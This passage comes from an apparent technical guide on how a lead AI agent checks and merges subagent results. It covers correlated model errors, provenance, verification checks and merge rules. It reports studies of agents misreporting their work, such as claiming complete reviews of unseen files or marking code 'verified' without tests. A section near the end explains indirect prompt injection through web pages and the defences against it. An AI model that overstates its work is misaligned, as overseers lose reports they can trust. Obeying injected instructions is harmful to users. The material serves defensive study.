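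The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, while the majority answer was right on 72.0% of all items. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but about one in 11 was wrong, compared with the one in 10,000 expected if the models' errors had been independent. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of the errors are disputable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

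The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of each pair of models among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

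In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs had predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2% of the problems, so the pairwise figures made voting look safer than it was. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

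### Two reports that rest on one source

Subagents can also share an error because they read the same source. Suppose two subagents, running on different models, both report that a company has 12,000 employees, and both found the number on the same web page. Their agreement is some evidence that they read the page correctly but no evidence that the page is correct, so the two reports should count as one when judging whether the number is true.

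The main agent can't always detect this from the reports. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, draw attention to a proof by Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, that no procedure that sees only the reports can handle both copies and independent reports correctly. The proof uses a yes-or-no question and these assumptions:

- "Yes" and "no" are equally likely before any report arrives.
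- Each report is right with probability p, which is above one half, and the main agent knows p.
- The second report is either an exact copy of the first or independent of it once the true answer is fixed. The main agent doesn't know which.

Suppose that both reports say "yes". If the second is a copy, it adds nothing, and the chance that "yes" is right remains p. If the reports are independent, the chance is

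p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.7, these probabilities are 70% and 84.5%. The main agent sees the same two reports in both situations, so any fixed rule has to give them the same probability. That probability will be off by at least half the gap, about 7 percentage points, in one of the two situations. Knowing how often reports are copies would help the main agent choose a good compromise, but it can't learn that from the two reports alone.

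In ordinary use, similar wording probably often reveals copied reports, but a program that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations can count writing styles instead of sources. Bara tested one such program. Rewriting the explanations without changing any evidence added 1.4 groups on average, while raising the number of underlying sources from one to four added 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial, since the rewritten explanations came from fixed templates.

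It would be wrong to discard every report after the first, because rereading a source can correct misreadings. Bara models a numerical estimate with two errors: the source's own error, with variance σ², and the subagent's reading error, with variance ν². If the reading errors of any two subagents have correlation γ, the average of m reports from one source has an error variance of

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

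Only the last term shrinks as m grows. In the experiment, a small model read invented memos and calculated a company's revenue, which averaged about 500. The correlation γ was 0.72, so most reading errors recurred. Averaging 32 reports on one memo reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87. Averaging 16 reports on 16 independent memos reduced it to 23.

Treating the 32 reports as independent also led to overconfidence. The 95% intervals for revenue contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 memos, the same calculation gave intervals that contained it 93% of the time.

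### Changing the model, the evidence or the method

A repetition join gains most from a change to whatever the subagents would otherwise get wrong together.

| Change | Errors it can expose | What the subagents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Misreadings peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to most models, the source, the brief |
| Different evidence | An outdated or false source | The model's habits, an earlier source behind both |
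| Different method | Slips in one procedure | Wrong inputs, an ambiguous question |
| Provenance on each claim | Several reports that rest on one source | A common origin that nobody recorded |

Zheng and colleagues compared the first two directly. In their simulation, an agent proposes an operation such as restarting a job or changing access rights, and two model calls check it against a data source that may be out of date. The operation goes ahead only if both approve. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both approved:

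| Second call | Same source as the first | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model, partly because the simulation deliberately included faults in shared sources. Some of the gain from the second model came from its strictness. On the shared source, it wrongly rejected 31% of safe proposals, compared with 12% for the first. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop. On a separate set of financial questions, the advantage of independent evidence disappeared, apparently because the checking models could not judge the answers well enough to use that evidence.

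Subagents should not run on different models if that makes them less accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly.

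A short calculation explains this. If two models each accept a false claim with probability e, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If each subagent's error rate e is 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering e to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so using a somewhat more accurate model can help more than using a more different one. But when the candidates were about equally good, Chen found that a varied group outperformed repeated samples from one model.

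Two subagents use different methods if, for example, one reads a company's profit from its annual report and the other calculates it from revenue and costs. If the first reads the wrong column, the second probably won't make the same mistake, though an error in the accounts would affect both. One of the methods can also be ordinary software. In a live test by Zheng and colleagues, a rule that a database enforced as it wrote each change allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials. A vote by two models with independent evidence allowed them in 5.6% of trials, every time because the data changed after the models had checked it.

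Provenance lets the join count sources instead of subagents, though it does not make any report more accurate. The return record already lists each claim's sources, so a program can group matching claims by source before counting them. If four subagents report 12,000 employees, three from one web page and one from a government filing, the merged result should list two sources.

Bara notes that provenance can show that two claims have a common source but can't prove that they don't, because two news sites may have rewritten the same press release. A subagent may also draw on what its model learned in training, which leaves no page to record. It makes sense to mark such a claim in the record as coming from the model's memory, and to count it once per model at the join, however many subagents repeat it.

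### What disagreement shows

If two subagents give incompatible answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. This holds however closely their errors are correlated, and we can conclude it without knowing the right answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the subagents are right, because both may be wrong.

Disagreement sets a minimum on the error rate. If two subagents disagree on 12% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. Agreement on the other 88% sets no upper limit, because they could both be wrong on any number of those questions.

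Gorbett and colleagues extend this idea to models that agree. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models do this, they share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one.

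A main agent can do the same by asking subagents whether company A earned more than company B, and separately whether B earned more than A. It can also treat a split vote as a reason to look further. Patel and colleagues describe five subagents that split three to two over whether a reported security flaw was "critical" or "high". Four more votes settled the rating as "critical", but a person also reviewed the case because of the initial split.

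A subagent in the minority may have seen something that the others missed. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they shared favored the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups running on the model Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Before accepting a majority answer, the main agent should therefore compare the evidence behind each answer and send a subagent to check any fact that only the minority reported.

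## Checking each result before it is merged

The main agent can compare answers only when several subagents have answered the same question. In a partition join, each part comes from one subagent, so the main agent has to check each part on its own merits before merging it. The return record is of limited help because the subagent writes much of it.

### How far an unchecked report can be trusted

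Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review tasks covering at least 100 files each, such as auditing the security of a billing service. They then compared each agent's final response with the record of what its tools had shown it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. Of the final responses from those runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Lyu and colleagues cite this finding and note that it holds even when agents have to delegate.

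The evidence on delegation comes from 1,200 further runs with six of the models, half with subagents required and half with subagents prohibited:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files seen | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading response | 80.7% | 93.8% |

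With subagents, misleading responses fell from 46% of all reviews to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the response disclosed this only 6% of the time, compared with 19% without subagents. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the problem is probably smaller on easier tasks.

Unsupported claims are also common in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Such claims often accompany real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the requested change was still missing.

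Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, found nine unsupported final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a main agent should mainly check results marked "success".

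A main agent may not notice an unreliable source without help. In an experiment from August 2026, Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied entirely on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies because they eventually contradicted honest reports. As the lying rate rose, accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models.

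Subagents' errors are usually not deliberate lies, but a main agent in a partition join has a harder task than the listener in one respect, because reports that cover different ground can't contradict each other. The main agent can create some overlap by giving two subagents a few of the same items.

It is less clear how much a coordinating agent reduces errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organizing agents across six benchmarks. It reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times when a program simply combined the agents' outputs, and 4.4 times when a central coordinator could check them. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on token use, not the number of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the multi-agent systems made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single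 agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that the amplification factor did not predict performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. Success was higher with a coordinator than without one on planning tasks (28% versus 17%) but lower on command-line tasks (28% versus 35%). A single agent did much better than either setup on planning tasks, at 57%.

### The error rate among accepted results

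To be useful, a check has to reject a larger share of wrong results than of right ones. Let e be the share of sub-results that are wrong, q the share of wrong results that the check catches, and f the share of right results that it rejects by mistake. A sub-result is wrong and passes with probability e(1 − q), and it is right and passes with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). The error rate among accepted results is therefore

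e(1 − q) / (e(1 − q) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sub-results are wrong, and that a check catches 90% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. The check accepts 5 wrong results and about 902 right ones, so about 0.55% of accepted results are wrong. A result merged from ten accepted parts is entirely right about 95% of the time, compared with 60% without a check. If the check catches only half of the wrong sub-results, this falls to about 76%.

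Mistaken rejections have little effect on accuracy in this example, but they waste work. The check rejects 45 wrong results and about 47 right ones, so roughly half of the parts sent back do not need redoing.

Yang and colleagues measured both rates for two ways of using GPT-6 Astra to check reports against the agent's records. One just asked the model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The other, called FaithDetector, picked out each checkable claim and looked for specific kinds of error.

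| | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (q) | 60% | 87% |
| Faithful claims flagged (f) | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Unfaithful share of the claims that passed | 9.8% | 3.3% |

About a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so even the plain question halved the error rate. FaithDetector cut it to a sixth of the original rate with the same model and records, which is a good reason to give a reviewer specific errors to look for.

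The ten-part calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that each rejected part is redone until it passes, with the same chance of error on each attempt. The second is that errors are independent, both between parts and between the subagent and the checker.

The first assumption fails when a subtask is hard. Suppose the average error rate of 5% comes from nine parts that subagents always get right and one that they get wrong half the time. After the 90% check, the hard part is still wrong 9.5% of the time, so the merged result is entirely correct about 90% of the time instead of 95%.

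If subagents always get the hard part wrong, retrying until a result passes the check means the main agent will eventually accept a wrong one. The check passes one in ten wrong results, so this takes ten attempts on average. A limit of three attempts reduces the chance of accepting a wrong result to 27%. After the third rejection, the main agent should try a different approach or list the part as missing.

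A checker with the same blind spots as the subagent violates the second assumption. Anchan and Sen account for this by lowering the share of errors caught from q to q(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how much the subagent and the checker fail together, as in the common-shock model of voting. If q is 90% and ρ is 0.5, the check catches only 45% of errors, and the chance that all ten parts are right is about 74%.

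### Six checks and what they can establish

The table lists the checks by how much they can establish, from least to most. A human decision comes last because only a person can settle whether the result is what the caller wanted, not because people are always more accurate than software.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The fields, units and ranges are as required | A wrong value in the right form | Almost nothing |
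| The subagent's own report | The subagent claims to have done the work | Skipped work and overstated success | Nothing extra |
| A second model's review | Another model found no fault | Errors that both models make | One or more model calls |
| Comparison with the cited source | The source supports the claim | Errors in the source | Reading the source again |
| Executable check | The result passes on the inputs tested, or satisfies a stated rule | Untested inputs, or a wrong rule | Little to run, often much to write |
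| Human decision | A person accepts the result for its purpose | Whatever the person did not examine | Attention and delay |

Format checks are worth running on every result because they use so few resources. They catch a missing currency, a date outside the requested year or a negative number of employees, but a result can pass them and still be wrong. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, small models gave more than 28,000 verdicts on proposed operations, all in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Depending on the model and its source, only 54% to 69% of the verdicts on the test proposals were correct.

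A "verified" field filled in by a subagent is still only the subagent's own report. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents set a field to "verified" without a relevant test of the final code in 22 of 510 runs of one setup and 32 of 510 runs of another. An AI assistant judged which runs fit this description, so the counts are approximate. A subagent's report is most useful as a list of claims to check by other means.

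A second model can spot a contradiction or a missing case, especially if it has not seen the author's reasoning. It can also mistake what it expects to read for what is there. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a file containing a mathematical proof with one faulty step. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then reported that it had checked every line. Asking the reviewer to copy out the exact sentence it is judging makes this substitution easier to detect.

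The next check compares the result with its source. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, and a model can then judge whether the sentence supports the claim. For a report on code, the source is the code and the record of the run. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but asking the plain question did not reveal it.

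Requiring a source for every claim also causes some claims to be wrongly rejected. FaithDetector flagged one claim, that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Comparing a claim with its source also can't reveal errors in the source, so important claims need a second source with a different origin.

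Executable checks give the same result every time, however convincing a report is, but they can miss errors on inputs they don't test. Lyu and colleagues studied 15 cases in which an agent in a long run with subagents changed shared code so that it rejected valid input. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own tests afterward, but none used an input that the change had broken. In one case, an edit broke any program with an import line, and the agent then ran 27 checks on one-line programs.

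A test can also pass without showing what the main agent needs to know. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client but hung when the user tried it with the real program. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Where possible, the test cases should come from the caller or from an agent that did not write the result.

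Human attention is the scarcest resource, so human decisions are best kept for unclear goals, conflicting evidence and actions that are hard to undo. But catching an error late also takes up people's time. When users challenged a false or unsupported claim, resolving it took a mean of 4.3 further user messages (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). The person deciding also needs to see the evidence, because a decision based only on the subagent's summary inherits the summary's errors.

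### Choosing checks when sources share a failure

The best check depends on what has probably gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues simulated a gate that could carry out each proposed operation, block it or pass it to a person, using 2,880 scenarios that covered 48 kinds of operation. Adding a new source improved a two-model vote more than adding a new model did. The shared source could be out of date in the same way as the agent's own data, while the independent source usually, but not always, showed the current state.

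The results for single checks show why mistaken rejections matter too. The last column follows from the formula for accepted results, with 44.2% of proposals unsafe at the start:

| Model and source | Unsafe proposals caught | Safe proposals rejected | Unsafe share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| First model, shared source | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Second model, shared source | 36% | 31% | 42% |
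| First model, independent source | 63% | 27% | 29% |
| Second model, independent source | 75% | 63% | 35% |

The second model with the independent source caught the most unsafe proposals, but it rejected so many safe ones that its approvals were less reliable than the first model's. With the shared source, the second model's approval was almost no indication that a proposal was safe.

Zheng and colleagues then built a controller that chose among 37 short sequences of checks based on the age of the data, signs of trouble in each source, and whether the target system could enforce an exact rule. For each combination of these conditions, it used the sequence that had best balanced cost, unsafe operations and safely completed tasks in training. A model check on the shared source cost 1 unit, an exact rule 2, a check on the independent source 3 and a human decision 10.

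| Policy | Tasks with an unsafe operation | Passed to a person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, shared source | 27.8% | 0% | 2.00 |
| One model, independent source | 16.5% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Controller with a low budget | 12.7% | 2.1% | 1.99 |
| Controller with a medium budget | 5.7% | 16.6% | 3.37 |
| Controller with a 5% risk target | 1.9% | 31.4% | 4.96 |

Choosing checks to suit the situation more than halved the number of unsafe operations, at about the same cost as having two models read one source. Much of the further improvement came from passing more cases to a person. The study assumed that this person was always right, and it also assumed the prices. When the researchers left certain kinds of fault out of the training data, the controller with the 5% target let through unsafe operations in 16% and 26% of the tasks with those faults. A team would therefore have to test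 its checks on its own failures, and again when a new kind of failure appears.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers took 192 unsafe proposals, showed the agent fresh evidence and let it try once more. Of the new proposals, 92% were still unsafe when the evidence came from the shared source, and 70% were when it came from the independent source. Retries can be unreliable, so a redone part needs the same check as the first attempt.

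A check is also no longer valid if something changes before the merge, as the live database test showed. At a join, software can record a fingerprint of the version that passed and refuse to merge any other.

### Instructions carried in a sub-result

Accuracy checks do not cover instructions to the main agent that appear in a sub-result. When a subagent opens a web page, the page's text enters the same context as the subagent's brief, and a language model does not always distinguish information from instructions. Someone who controls a page can exploit this by including instructions for AI agents, such as to recommend a product or send a file to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

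A subagent may follow a request it finds on a stranger's page, or it may copy the request into its report. If it copies the request, the main agent receives it from a subagent it normally trusts, often without seeing where it came from. The consequences can then be worse, because the main agent usually has wider permissions than the subagent. Anthropic notes that agents have had little exposure to, and have few defenses against, senders who try to exploit them.

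Typed data leaves much less room for a subagent's result to carry instructions to the main agent. If the brief asks for a company's number of employees, the subagent can return a whole number, a date and the address of the page. Ordinary software checks the types and passes on only those fields. A whole number can't contain an instruction, but it can be wrong, so the main agent still needs to compare it with another source.

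Some sub-results have to contain sentences. Software can limit their length, label them as quoted outside material and keep them separate from the main agent's instructions. Labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the main agent still reads the text. If merging only requires joining reports end to end, a program can do it, so the agent that holds the permissions never has to read them.

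Limits on permissions reduce the harm when an instruction does get through. A subagent that reads outside pages rarely needs to see confidential files, send messages or change anything. The main agent should not be able to delete data, spend money or send files based on a sub-result alone. A gate like the one Zheng and colleagues studied can check each such operation just before it happens. An exact rule in the target system applies no matter why the agent proposed the operation. Zheng and colleagues did not test their gate against deliberate attacks, so it does not replace the other protections.

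If a check finds that a sub-result contains text addressed to an agent, the main agent should not act on that text. The software can mark the sub-result as failed, record the page the text came from, and give the same brief to a new subagent that does not open that page.

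## Merging reports, findings and answers

Sub-results that pass their checks can still overlap, conflict or leave gaps when the main agent combines them. The merge rule determines how many of these problems readers can see in the merged result.

### Six merge rules and one disputed figure

Suppose that a main agent asks three subagents how many people a company employed at the end of 2025. Each reads its source correctly, but the reports conflict:

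| Report | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | The company's website, which gives no date |
| B | 12,000 | A news article that took the number from the website |
| C | 9,400 | The annual report for December 31, 2025, which lists 2,500 contractors separately |

The website's figure probably includes contractors, because 9,400 and 2,500 add up to nearly 12,000. Six merge rules give six different results:

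| Merge rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Concatenation (joining the reports end to end) | Three paragraphs, two with 12,000 and one with 9,400 |
| Union with duplicates removed | 12,000 and 9,400 |
| Voting | 12,000 |
| Selection of one report, here the one with the latest official source | 9,400 |
| A program over typed records, here one that averages the figures | 11,133 |
| A model that writes a synthesis | Possibly "about 12,000 people, including contractors" |

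Voting counts the website twice, because the news article copied it. Selection happens to give the best answer, but the reader doesn't learn that the company's own website has a different figure. The average appears in no source. A better program would first compare the dates and definitions in the records, then return both figures and mark them as a conflict. A model might explain the discrepancy correctly on one run and attribute the 12,000 to the annual report on the next.

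The rules also differ in whether the order and grouping of the reports affect the result:

| Merge rule | Does order matter? | Does grouping matter? | What it loses | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Yes, so the program should follow the order of the briefs | No | Nothing | None, but it leaves contradictions unmarked |
| Union | Only if similar items count as duplicates | Only if similar items count as duplicates | How many subagents reported each item, unless it keeps a count | Two different findings become one |
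| Voting | Only in a tie | Yes, if groups pass on only their winners | Minority answers and all the reasons | A wrong majority beats a right answer |
| Selection | Not with fixed scores and no ties | Not with fixed scores and no ties | Everything in the other attempts | It picks a wrong attempt |
| Program | Not for sums or counts | Not for sums or counts | Anything without a field in the record | One wrong rule affects every merge |
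| Model synthesis | Yes | Yes | Details, doubts and sources, in ways that are hard to predict | Unsupported claims and wrong citations |

Suppose a program takes the union of bug reports, treats two bugs as the same if they are at most ten lines apart, and keeps whichever report arrives first. Three subagents report bugs at lines 100, 108 and 116. If the reports arrive in that order, the program keeps those for lines 100 and 116. If the report for line 108 arrives first, the program keeps only that one. The result also depends on arrival order when a model judges similarity, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C.

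Merging votes in stages can reverse the majority. Suppose nine subagents vote in three groups of three. Two groups vote yes by two to one, and the third votes no unanimously. A vote among the group winners gives yes, although five of the nine subagents voted no. Passing on each group's vote counts, rather than only its winner, avoids this. Selection can also be unstable if a model compares attempts in pairs, since it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

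### Why summaries of summaries are not associative

A summary leaves out details before anyone knows whether they will matter when the summary is merged with the next report. Suppose three reports count customer complaints, and each merged summary has room for only the most common complaint and its count. Merging the first two reports then discards the counts for all other complaints, which may be needed to find the most common complaint across all three.

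| Report | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 6 |

Merging the first two reports gives 10 complaints about price and 9 about delivery, so the summary keeps only "price, 10". The third report has 6 about delivery, so the final answer is price. Merging the second and third reports first gives "delivery, 11". The first report then raises delivery to 15, against 10 for price, so the final answer is delivery. Adding up the full tables would give delivery however the program grouped them.

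Summaries written by a model have the same problem, and no fixed rule determines what they drop. *H-Mem+* (2026) analyzes an idealized tree in which each summary is the average of those below it, but notes that arranging a model's free-form summaries in a tree does not make them behave like averages.

Each merge can also lose or invent details. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares merging passages one at a time with merging pairs in parallel. To reduce 16 reports to one, merging one at a time may rewrite the earliest report 15 times, while merging in pairs rewrites each report 4 times. If every rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving a given detail, independently of the others, the detail survives 15 rewrites 46% of the time and 4 rewrites 81% of the time. Merging all 16 reports in one pass would preserve it 95% of the time, if they fit in the context window and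 the longer input causes no extra errors.

Real losses are less regular. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of document edits in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. That is equivalent to about 1.4% per interaction, but the damage came from a few severe errors rather than many small ones. These were edits to one document, so the figure is only a rough guide to repeated merging.

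If the reports don't fit in one context, adding source text at each level of merging helps. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), a manual analysis found that summaries were most faithful when the model received extracts from the source along with the earlier summaries. Replacing the summaries with source passages tended to make the result too specific.

### Errors that the merging model adds

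Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems that write research reports with citations. They compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received. A sentence was faulty if the inputs did not support it or if it lost the citations that came with them. These are the results for AI-Q, a system from Nvidia:

| Part of AI-Q | Share with a mistake |
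|---|---|
| Extracts from a single document | 3.8% |
| Summaries of all the documents from one search | 62.0% |
| Research notes | 70.8% |
| The main agent's text | 30.9% |

The models differed between roles, so the table does not isolate the effect of merging. But another of the systems used GPT-5 nano, a very small model, to summarize single documents, and only 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained mistakes. Summarizing one document accurately seems much easier than combining several.

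In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent. About 30% of the main agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest involved citations. The 84.7% figure may overstate the main agent's share, because the tracing worked backward from the final report and stopped at the first agent with an error. If a subagent invented a claim and the main agent then introduced an error in its citation, only the main agent's error counted. The figure also depends on a model judge, which agreed exactly with human labels 76% of the time.

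Two small changes to AI-Q each raised the share of claims with adequate support from 64.5% to about 70%, with no measurable loss of quality. One replaced the research notes with extracts from the pages they cited, and the other was an instruction to the main agent not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The order of the inputs matters too. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model that combined five answers did better when the most accurate models' answers came last. Giving it each model's accuracy improved results on two benchmarks and worsened them on a third. A main agent that always lists sub-results in the same order may therefore favor the same subagent every time.

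*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as main agents on eight tasks. Another model graded how well they divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. The main agents received their lowest grades overall for combining results, especially when writing long surveys and filling in tables from web searches. The main agents could not use tools themselves, which may have made combining harder than it is in products where the main agent can open a source.

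The same study provides some evidence that subagents can improve results more than spending the same amount on a single agent. On survey writing, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 when it could revise its work until it had spent as much as a team, and 40.5 as the main agent of a team. The team could use several other models, so some of the gain may come from that variety.

Written lessons from earlier runs also raised the score of GPT-5.4, the best main agent, from 48.2 to 54.7 on surveys and from 38.7 to 41.6 on web tables. But lessons from other tasks lowered Haiku's score on web tables, in one case from 19.1 to 11.4. Instructions for merging should therefore come from the same kind of task.

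### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an early commercial product in which a model wrote the merged report. A lead agent saved its plan outside its context, started three to five subagents and waited for all of them to finish. It then read their findings and either started more subagents or wrote the report. A separate citation agent compared the report with the source documents and located the passages to cite.

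With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. The gain is relative, so a score of 40 would have become 76. One test question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That task suits a partition join because each company's list is separate and a program could combine them.

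Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. A multi-agent run therefore used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent, and some of the gain probably came from that extra work.

Since then, single agents have become far more capable, Anthropic has begun advising businesses to keep fewer permanent subagents, and Claude Code can now run the join as a script. But the basic arrangement is still one lead agent with temporary subagents. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but still struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

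A citation agent that adds sources after the report is written may cite a page on the right subject for a sentence that claims more than the page supports. It needs permission to delete or weaken such sentences, and a link from each claim to the subagent's original source would make its work easier.

### Giving the aggregator the full record

A repetition join can lose a right answer even when one of the attempts found it. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, built an aggregator called AggAgent that can look up how each attempt reached its answer. It starts with the final answers and basic facts about each attempt, such as the number of steps. The rest of each record stays outside its context until it retrieves it, by searching for keywords or reading a range of steps in full. It can then submit a new answer.

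The researchers ran eight attempts on each task and compared several merge rules on six benchmarks of web search and research. The table shows average scores for three open-weight models, with the same model making the attempts and merging them:

| Merge rule | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no merge | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
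| Selection of the most confident attempt | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Synthesis from final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| Synthesis from a summary of each attempt | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Voting is at a disadvantage here because it applies only to the three benchmarks with a single short answer. On the others, the researchers used the score of one attempt instead.

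AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts. Summarizing every attempt before merging added 41% and produced worse results. On a set of hard medical questions that require long answers, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 with one attempt, 7.4 when it merged summaries and 28.0 with AggAgent.

On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, at least one of GLM-4.7-Flash's eight attempts was right on 58.7% of questions. Majority voting scored 32.7% and AggAgent scored 56.0%, so AggAgent lost few of the available right answers. It lost more of them on difficult academic questions, where at least one attempt was right 51% of the time and AggAgent scored 37.4%.

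Lee and colleagues then examined cases in which at least one of MiniMax-M2.5's attempts was correct but AggAgent submitted a wrong answer. In about 60% of them, AggAgent had found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it. It failed to find the evidence much less often. Better search tools would not help much in these cases, but a separate check of how AggAgent used the evidence might. The sample was small and covered only one model.

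A variant of AggAgent that had to select one attempt was competitive on search questions, where an attempt is usually either right or wrong. It did much worse on research reports because good material was spread over several attempts. AggAgent itself could sometimes assemble a right answer from eight wrong ones.

The attempts' records were useful mainly for the tool results they contained. AggAgent's average score fell by 0.03 to 2.8 points when it could not read the attempts' written reasoning. A main agent can therefore judge attempts mostly by their tool results, which also makes it less likely to adopt a persuasively argued mistake.

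### How discussion loses a right answer

Some systems let agents discuss their answers before the merge. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer, using open-weight models on questions in finance, medicine, coding and other fields. They compared these with 500 discussions that ended well:

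| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong interpretation that persists | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the main difference was whether the agents corrected them. Problems with consensus increased in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. This is a good reason to save every answer before showing it to another agent.

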